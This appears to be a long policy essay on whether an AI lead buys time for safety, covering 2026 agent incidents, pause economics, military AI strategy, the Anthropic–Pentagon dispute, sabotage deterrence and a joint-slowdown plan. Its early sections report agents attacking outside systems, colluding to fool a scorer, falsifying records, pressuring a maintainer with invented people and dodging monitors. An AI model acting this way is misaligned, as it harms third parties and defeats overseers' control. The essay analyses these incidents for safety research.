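OpenAI's case was the largest. In early July it started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks, each meant to work alone. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks with no solution. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they could produce the correct answer to any task by cheating, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got it. Hundreds then worked together on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly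 to learn how the scorer worked, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence of this, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

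In the British case, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, the model took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

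The clearest evidence of recklessness comes from a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It recreated the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When it was also explicitly told not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. In a wider comparison, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. Teaching a model to recognise harm is therefore not enough to stop it from causing harm during a long, difficult task.

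The evidence of concealment is more mixed. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and more than 7 percent of the records investigators examined contained false outputs. But these were small, easily noticed trials, and Greenblatt wrote in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents, but in the British case the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged it.

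Oversight failed in every case, at least at first. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic discovered a January incident in August. It also found in tests that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the incident as not real. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably detected the behaviour. UK AISI's general security system flagged unusual traffic three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

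Outsiders also had limited ways to check OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues, from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at the company for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from it. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators could not query the model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity.

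These incidents are poor evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have. The agents were trying to complete the tasks people had given them, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond those tasks. Hacking tests require a model to attack something, and an unsolvable task encourages it to look for a way around the rules. People could still stop the agents once they noticed what was happening, and no incident tested whether a system far more capable than its operators would let them do that.

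They did reveal a weakness in directing and correcting a system, the other parts of control. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack, the stated reason was usually a practical obstacle rather than the harm the attack would cause. A stronger model would run into fewer obstacles, so more capability could make this weakness more dangerous.

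### Two sources of danger

A capable system poses a risk for as long as it exists, because it might attack somebody or a thief might copy it. Each new system adds another risk when developers switch it on, because they cannot reliably predict its behaviour from that of its predecessors. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the first a state risk and the second a step risk. Delay gives people time to prepare for the next step, but it can also prolong their exposure to the systems they already have.

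An example with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose switching on the next system today would carry a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and each month of preparation cuts the remaining chance by a tenth. Existing systems carry their own monthly risk, which ends if the next system works safely, perhaps because it can defend against them. The table gives the total chance of catastrophe.

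| Delay before the next step | Existing systems carry a 1% risk per month | Existing systems carry a 0.2% risk per month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 months | 17.1% | 15.1% |
| 6 months | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| 12 months | 16.4% | 7.9% |
| 24 months | 22.7% | 6.2% |

When existing systems are fairly dangerous, the best delay is about eight months, and waiting two years is worse than not waiting. When they are safer, even a two-year delay is better than none. Gan's value for a month reflects the balance of the same two effects. Securing today's models therefore makes a later pause more useful, and a leader could begin that work without slowing its research.

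The assumption that a safe successor would remove the danger from existing systems favours speed. If the successor left that danger in place and added a new one, waiting would not increase anyone's exposure to existing systems, which would continue either way.

The incidents of 2026 were mostly examples of the danger of having capable systems. A pause in training would not have prevented attacks by models that companies were already testing. Better isolation would have helped more, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But isolation becomes harder as agents improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone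 to solve the problem.

### Whether researchers make use of the time

Some evidence suggests that safety work makes the next models less dangerous. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on.

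Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether newer Claude models had become better aligned or only better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 2 percent of the runs they examined, while newer Anthropic models did so more often. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, months of apparent progress may disappear when it starts real work.

Some tests also take time that more computing power cannot shorten. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wider use of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The runs behind Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a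 24-hour review could not have covered the longest of them from start to finish.

The incidents support a common objection to delay, that safety researchers need the strongest models both as subjects and as assistants. Researchers limited to the chatbots of 2023 could not have studied how 1,200 agents organise themselves. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI services to analyse roughly 1,300 extremely long transcripts, far more than three people could read in the time they had. AISI found that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview almost never refused to help with safety research.

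Such assistants may have the same faults as the systems they examine. A passage of the METR report quoted on LessWrong describes an AI reviewer that failed to make clear that an agent's code change was malicious and deceptive, and a second AI reviewer that suggested the first might have overstated the concern. AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. If researchers rely on an assistant for thousands of experiments, it could mislead them by sabotaging even a few.

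The objection is a good reason not to stop before anyone has a model worth studying. It is a weaker reason to hurry from that model to its successor, since a slower pace gives researchers longer with each model, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. But researchers also need access to the model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and barred even its own researchers from accessing it. This removed the danger of running the model, but it also removed an opportunity to find out why the model had behaved as it did.

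### What safety work costs in months

In November 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the best-known estimate of what safety rules would cost the leader. Alexander put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models, at about $5 million and $15 million, so a large company might spend $25 million on similar tests. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, which makes the tests about a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies suggested 1 percent, mainly because of staff, complexity and delay. Alexander added another 1 percent for future requirements such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips.

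Alexander equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of the advantage adds the same number of months, safety measures that raise the computing power needed by a fraction *f* use up log₁₀(1 + *f*) of the lead. The table applies this formula to an 18-month lead, the middle of Alexander's range, and to the present lead of about three months, assuming a tenfold advantage in both cases.

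| Extra cost of safety work | Share of the lead used up | Out of 18 months | Out of three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 5 days | Less than a day |
| 20% | 8% | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| 100% | 30% | 5 months | 4 weeks |

The 2 percent row uses Alexander's upper figure. The 20 percent row is roughly what it would take to extend OpenAI's monitoring to everything a company does, since that monitoring uses a fifth as much computing power as the models it covers. On these figures, a leader could do far more safety work than any current law requires without losing its lead.

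Pauses would use up much more of a lead than testing and disclosure rules. If OpenAI's two-week pause in August had covered all its research, it would have used about 15 percent of a three-month lead, and a one-year pause would last four times as long as that lead. Alexander's estimate is therefore a good answer to people who say that testing and disclosure rules would lose the race, but it does not show that the leader would have time to solve the control problem, because tests can reveal a failure without fixing it.

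The estimate of the lead is also out of date. A tenfold advantage in computing power was expected to give a lead of at least a year, but an advantage of at least sevenfold now comes with a lead of only about three months.

### Losing the lead without slowing down

Policies unrelated to safety can use up a lead much faster. Astral Codex Ten cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without chip smuggling and ten times as much with it. Direct sales of advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about twofold. Under the formula above, a fall from tenfold to twofold would use up 70 percent of the lead, more than twice as much as doubling the cost of training would.

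Rivals can eliminate a lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, or reduce it gradually by distilling the model. Some safety precautions also protect the lead. Keeping a model private during testing prevents rivals from distilling it, and data centre security that contains a hostile AI also keeps out spies, so Alexander thinks safety rules might even lengthen the American lead.

A national lead is also a poor guide to how much time one company has. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped for two months, it might lose its customers and best researchers to the other long before a Chinese company caught up. A leading company that pauses alone can use only its lead over its nearest competitor. The government could let it use more of the national lead by making all of the company's domestic rivals pause too.

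### The choice in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, shows how these pressures could combine. Alexander was one of its five authors, and Manuel reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its own models to speed up AI research. Its American competitors start out three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind by mid-2026. OpenBrain tightens its security, but too late to stop China from stealing the weights of its Agent-2 model in February 2027.

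Later that year, OpenBrain's researchers find worrying but inconclusive signs that a much stronger system, Agent-4, is misaligned. DeepCent is only about two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending, the company keeps using it, and Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals and eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. The government also gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, so even the successful slowdown needs more than the company's original lead.

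The committee's problem is realistic, although a story cannot show that either ending is likely. The leader has to act on ambiguous evidence when waiting for better evidence is riskiest. In July 2026, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, after studying the transcripts more closely, it concluded that the models had been misaligned. That correction took more than a month, which would be over half of OpenBrain's remaining lead. A leader also cannot count on clearer warnings later. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

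### Evidence that a lead has bought safety

The most direct sign that a lead buys time to secure control would be a leader that had a stronger system ready and left it unused while rivals caught up. The leader would have to announce in advance which problem it was trying to solve and which result would end the wait. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell a pause for safety from a shortage of chips or a product that was not ready to sell.

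The pause would then have to change how models behave when they do not suspect they are being tested. Researchers could compare the old and new models on ordinary internal work, with the same tools and permissions, and count how often each exceeded its instructions. Fewer attacks in tests that the models could recognise would be much weaker evidence, for the reason Järviniemi and colleagues give.

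A company would also gain some control by detecting incidents faster, even if its models still misbehaved. Auditors could test this by secretly staging harmless imitations of past incidents and measuring how long the company took to notice them. A drop from seven months for a real incident in 2026 to a few minutes for a staged one in 2027 would be such a gain.

It is harder to show that developers understand why failures happen. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate how the most serious ones arose from training, ideally with independent researchers. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. If a company found the cause of a failure, removed it and saw the improvement last through several more capable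 models, that would be strong evidence that it had used its lead well. If the same failures came back with each new model, a longer lead would mostly postpone the danger.

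## Military advantage now against catastrophe later

A government that is ahead in AI can use its lead to make systems safer or its armed forces stronger. The military benefit arrives early, officials can see it, and their own country gets all of it. A catastrophe would come later, nobody can estimate its probability well, and every country would share the damage. Even a government that takes the danger seriously may therefore keep choosing speed over safety.

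### A break-even rule

Suppose a temporary military edge is worth a fraction *b* of everything a state values, and racing for it raises the chance of losing everything by *r*. The state gains about *b* and gives up about *r*, so racing is justified only if *r* is smaller than *b*. If the edge is worth 1 percent of everything the state values, racing is justified only if it adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of losing everything.

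The exact limit on added risk is (1 − *p*)*b* / (1 + *b*), where *p* is the risk the state already faces and *b* is the value of its edge. A state enjoys its edge only if it survives, so a higher existing risk lowers the limit. If *p* is 50 percent, an edge worth 1 percent justifies adding less than half a percentage point of risk.

A military advantage that saved a country from conquest would be worth far more than 1 percent. But most advances in military AI bring smaller gains, such as faster planning or cheaper drones, and lose much of their value once a rival copies them.

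Officials can easily misapply the rule. An official who expects to leave office before the danger arrives might count only a quarter of the loss, and would then accept almost four percentage points of risk for the same military advantage. Officials can also count drones and hours saved, but nobody can tell whether skipping a test raised the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a point or by two points.

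The rule also leaves out other countries. One country's military edge is largely another's loss, so the world gains little for the added risk. If the rival does the same, even the racing country gains nothing. Suppose two states each add 0.9 percentage points of risk every year for an edge worth 1 percent. Every step satisfies the rule, but the edges cancel out, and after ten years the combined chance of catastrophe is about 17 percent.

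*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. That is more than 3,000 times stricter than the limit for an edge worth 1 percent.

A military could also lose control without making an obviously reckless decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will keep replacing people with faster and cheaper AI systems, because turning down a better system "may appear irresponsible". As operations become more complex and harder to follow, people can no longer meaningfully supervise them. By then, a country that removed AI from its armed forces would be powerless against rivals that had kept it.

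### The Pentagon's case for speed

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote in it that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a line Arbel and Tokson quote. He reasoned that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

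Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Seven leading projects must report every month on how fast they are moving. One of them develops AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. A "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by law. Officials must remove obstacles in areas that include testing and certification, and weigh risks "as if we were at war". The unclassified text requires measures of speed, usage and effect on missions, but not of how often systems exceed their instructions or how quickly people can stop them.

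Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment" or estimate either of the risks he compared. Speed may well be worth the risk if he meant a planning assistant that sometimes gives bad advice, which an officer can reject, but it is harder to justify if he meant an agent that attacks targets nobody gave it.

There are good arguments for adopting new models quickly. With an American lead of about three months, a department that takes three months longer than the Chinese military to adopt new models has no advantage in the models it uses. Early use also reveals faults that laboratory tests miss, and Hegseth wants projects in which "failure accelerates learning and improvement". In wartime, people can die because of delays. These arguments work well for failures that people can notice and survive, but they don't justify hurrying with a system whose first serious failure might be impossible to recover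 from.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on June 5, makes a similar case. Trump wrote that AI can protect soldiers and reduce harm to civilians, and that competitors are already using autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. But unlike Hegseth's strategy, the memorandum also requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

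Trump's memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. These come close to what AI safety researchers mean by control and alignment. Trump gave agencies 120 days to propose standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing risk, and told them to prioritise research on controllability.

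Both documents can be right if operators can reliably correct a misaligned system, because imperfect alignment would then be tolerable. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to doubt that they can, since the developers were slow to notice what their agents had done. A military that adopts new models within 30 days would have to notice such failures much faster.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz read the memorandum fairly favorably. Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks it requires speed and safeguards together. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change. He approves of making commanders accountable for how they use AI, but questions whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out the policy.

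### The dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to the department's AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a later court opinion to reconstruct the dispute. On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

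Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon was also concerned about reliability, because it feared that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation.

The courts have disagreed so far. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that in August a federal judge in California found "unlawful retaliation". That ruling struck down a designation Hegseth had made under one law. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold his designation under another law and rejected the retaliation claim. On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the appeals court to reconsider. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.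 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case.

This is mostly a dispute about political control. Trump's June memorandum largely takes the department's side. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's approval and, with limited exceptions, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

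Such a rule makes sense because soldiers should not have to rely on a weapon that its supplier can switch off, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the United States fights. But the rule removes one of the few parties outside the chain of command that could stop a dangerous system or refuse to take part in an abuse. Nguyen points out that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides which uses are acceptable.

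The dispute is also evidence about competition. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. Brundage suggested that some customers may reward careful companies, but the Pentagon punished a company for keeping a limit. That limit, however, was on what people could do with Claude, so the case does not show that the Pentagon would punish a company for delaying a model the company could not control.

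### Accidents under military competition

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former US navy secretary Richard Danzig warned that the American military would sometimes lose control of its own technology. He accepted that the United States has strong reasons to seek better technology than its adversaries. But he argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security", because deterrence discourages attacks and does nothing to prevent accidents.

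Danzig draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems to argue that militaries should expect accidents, sabotage and unplanned interactions when they adopt complex and unfamiliar technologies. Rivals usually copy an innovation soon afterwards, and some will be less careful with it. Getting ahead can therefore increase the risk to the leading country. Danzig also doubts that requiring a person to approve what a machine does, known as keeping people "in the loop", offers much protection, and he expects it to offer less over time.

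In 1958, an American bomber accidentally dropped a nuclear bomb because a shackle failed. The bomb's conventional explosives damaged a house and barn and injured several people, but a nuclear explosion was impossible because the crew had not installed the nuclear material. Newer weapons lacked that protection because they had the nuclear material sealed inside, which made them quicker to use. The United States also kept some of its armed bombers in the air so that a Soviet surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

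On January 24, 1961, one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs near the town of Goldsboro. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *Not Your Grandfather's Nukes*, the fall triggered five of the six safety switches on one bomb, leaving a single mechanism to prevent a nuclear explosion. Records published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, also cover later bomber crashes in Spain and Greenland. American weapons had no rigorous protection against fires and crashes until the 1970s, when engineers at Sandia National Laboratories won a long campaign for better designs.

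The Soviet biological weapons programme had a deadlier accident in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning such weapons, so it could not admit what had happened and blamed contaminated meat. Documents from the National Security Archive show how little outsiders knew at first. The earliest report, in October 1979, was a brief article without details in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. The two superpowers argued about the cause throughout the 1980s, and the question was settled only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

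In each case, a government took a risk to gain strength against an enemy and endangered its own citizens first. Goldsboro shows how the desire to be ready for war can reduce the margin of safety, and Sverdlovsk shows how secrecy can keep other countries from learning from an accident. Two well-known cases cannot establish how often such accidents happen. Both were also local, whereas an AI that escaped human control could copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to remove it.

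### What a decisive advantage would require

In the June memorandum, Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over every adversary. Better drones and cyberweapons might be enough for a decisive advantage over a country without nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed rival could still destroy the winner's cities.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts, for example by suddenly disabling their power grids and communications, but could not stop a nuclear attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also stop a nuclear attack, probably by combining several methods, such as tracking submarines, confusing the rival's commanders and shooting down missiles.

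A strategic monopoly is hard to achieve because a few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, each on its own missile. An attacker destroys some on the ground or at sea, the rival launches the rest, and each launched missile has the same independent chance of getting past the attacker's defences.

| Destroyed before launch | Share of launched warheads intercepted | Expected hits | Chance that none gets through |
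|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 98% | 90% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 98% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

Even in the last row, the attacker has a 6 percent chance of losing at least one city. Real defences would be less predictable, because one software fault could disable every interceptor at once. The attacker could test the parts but not the whole system, so it would have to risk its cities on a plan it had never tried. The United States spent heavily on missile defence in the 1980s without coming close to these figures.

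Superintelligence might solve the engineering problems, but the leader would still have to build the sensors and interceptors, install them and keep the rival from noticing. A three-month lead leaves little time for that. The advantage would also start to shrink once the rival built its own superintelligence or found cheap countermeasures, such as more missiles or better decoys. It would last only if the leader kept extending its lead or stopped the rival by force.

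Subnuclear dominance is easier to reach and could still be valuable. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threats to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because they created such a high risk of Armageddon. For the same reason, a country that lost its satellites or a disputed island to a rival with better AI might accept the loss rather than start a nuclear war. This is the best military argument for a modest lead. But the advantage is limited and temporary, so the break-even rule allows only a small added risk of catastrophe.

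### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war. It also let the United States promise to defend Western Europe while sending most of its soldiers home.

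The four-year American nuclear monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet policy. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and blockaded West Berlin. American nuclear threats were weaker than they looked, partly because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. The monopoly also gave Stalin an urgent reason to get his own bomb.

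The United States would probably have had to attack the Soviet Union to make its nuclear monopoly permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. American leaders did not launch any. A country that hopes for a permanent advantage from superintelligence would face a similar choice, unless it could disarm its rival without killing many people.

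The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but this gave it much less than dominance. Nobody can say exactly what the monopoly achieved, because Stalin might have gone further without it. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that theorists and historians have failed to fully explain important American decisions about nuclear weapons. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a superintelligence, unlike an atomic bomb, could speed up research on every kind of weapon at once.

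### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that fears a strategic monopoly has good reason to act before anyone achieves one. The Manhattan Trap treats the danger of attack as a cost of racing. Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) think the same danger could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

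A rival's superintelligence would threaten a country's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to disable any project that seems likely to produce one, and expect that knowing this will discourage states from starting. If they are right, MAIM would correct part of the tilt toward speed, since a country that raced would pay an early and visible price of its own. The attacks would escalate in steps:

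1. spying on a developer's staff, messages and buildings
2. secret sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. physical attacks on those sites
5. threats against targets unrelated to AI

Developers would struggle to protect themselves. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance, put large data centres far from cities, improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and leave ordinary AI services alone.

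*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents for sabotage. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's, and the United States used them against North Korea's. All of these targets were far weaker than the United States or China is today, and North Korea went on building nuclear weapons. The cases show that sabotage can delay a project, but they are weaker evidence that two superpowers could threaten each other with it for years without going to war.

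*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also points out that each side needs to see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it. That is hard to do when OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing. A foreign spy might have to recognise a dangerous project inside a data centre that also serves ordinary customers. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. A government might bomb a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

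Hendrycks and colleagues think the unpredictability of training helps hide secret sabotage, because a developer may blame a failure on chance. But a developer could also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage and retaliate. Corrupting a model's weights might make it less obedient as well as less capable, and so cause the loss of control that the sabotage was meant to prevent.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that, in the longer term, secret sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working if AI makes monitoring and computer security much better. Deterrence would then depend on threats to fire missiles at a nuclear-armed country. Kissinger's problem applies again, because a threat to risk nuclear war over a data centre is hard to believe. The threat becomes credible only when the government making it thinks its survival is at stake, and by then that government may really attack. Hendrycks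 and colleagues consider physical attacks a last resort and probably unnecessary, but that depends on the milder methods continuing to work.

Automated warfare would make such a crisis harder to manage. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing would make military AI develop faster and leave leaders less time to decide, and that governments might even let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A government with only minutes to work out whether a cooling system failed by accident or was attacked could make a fatal mistake.

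Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay superintelligence than to keep the peace permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They think the threat of attack would give both sides a reason to accept inspections, since a country that can prove its data centres are harmless is less likely to lose them.

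## Whether rivals can slow down together

A country that accepts inspections to avoid sabotage still needs to know what the inspectors will look for and what it gets in return. An agreement to slow AI down has to define what it limits, expose cheating before the cheater gains from it, and give each side a reason to stay in.

A limit works only if somebody can measure it. Inspectors can count chips, but under a ban on "dangerous research" the parties would argue over every experiment. Detection also has to be fast relative to the time cheating takes. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 10 percent chance each month of finding a secret project. A project that takes two years then has about an 8 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one that takes a month has a 90 percent chance.

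An agreement to slow down may not last when governments or the balance of power change, because in an assurance game each side holds back only while it expects the other to. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* takes arms control as the clearest precedent. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the war in Ukraine undid them, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

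### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its six authors wrote it as a year-by-year story, but they present it as a recommendation and not a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, and a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040. The deal has three steps:

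1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
2. They locate the existing chips, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide. Sales records lead to most of the rest.
3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can watch what the other is doing.

Both countries stop AI development for about six months in 2029 while they install the monitoring equipment. They then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities until the mid-2030s, when they stop again at the level of the best human experts. The authors think people could keep such systems locked inside secure data centres even if they were misaligned. Huge numbers of these systems would then work on alignment, and nobody would develop more capable AI until they had solved it.

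Companies would also have to publish their training methods and the activity logs of their research data centres in real time, while keeping model weights and customers' conversations private. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, defended this rule in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He said government auditors who visit once a month might mistake dangerous research for harmless work, but rival companies reading the logs would have the skill to recognise it and a motive to report it. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in chips.

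Kokotajlo puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Even if they did, he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. He still prefers the plan to the present course because he thinks a race would more likely than not end with AI systems turning on people. If a race carried a 55 percent risk, adopting the plan would lower it by 40 percentage points. Given the 5 to 20 percent chance of adoption, the expected reduction is two to eight points.

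Some people would rather shut AI development down altogether. Kokotajlo doubts that a shutdown would last and fears development would resume at full speed when it ended. He says he might change his mind if countries could make agreements that stayed stable for decades.

### How much hidden computing power matters

The AI Futures Project assumes that each government will cheat as much as it can. It estimates that inspectors could trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

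A rough calculation shows where such a figure could come from. The project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the same rule holds for smaller amounts, a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would take about 19 times as long as a project with the rest. The last column of the table applies the same invented 10 percent monthly chance of detection to the faster case.

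| Share of chips hidden | Time needed if the declared chips could do it in a year | Time needed if they could do it in a month | Chance that the faster project finishes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 19 years | 19 months | 14% |
| 3% | 11 years | 11 months | 30% |
| 10% | 5 years | 5 months | 61% |

The second and third columns illustrate a point Kokotajlo makes in the interview. Anyone who fears that a small hidden cluster could build superintelligence within two years must also believe that today's largest data centres could do it within months. Hidden chips are therefore a weak argument for continuing the race, since the race would be even more dangerous if a small hidden cluster could build superintelligence that quickly.

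The 1.5 percent figure may be too low. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smuggled chips in China make up about 3 percent of the world total. Many of these chips presumably sit in large data centres that inspectors could find. But Kokotajlo worries that the Chinese government may not know where they all are, so it could not prove its good faith even if it wanted to. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

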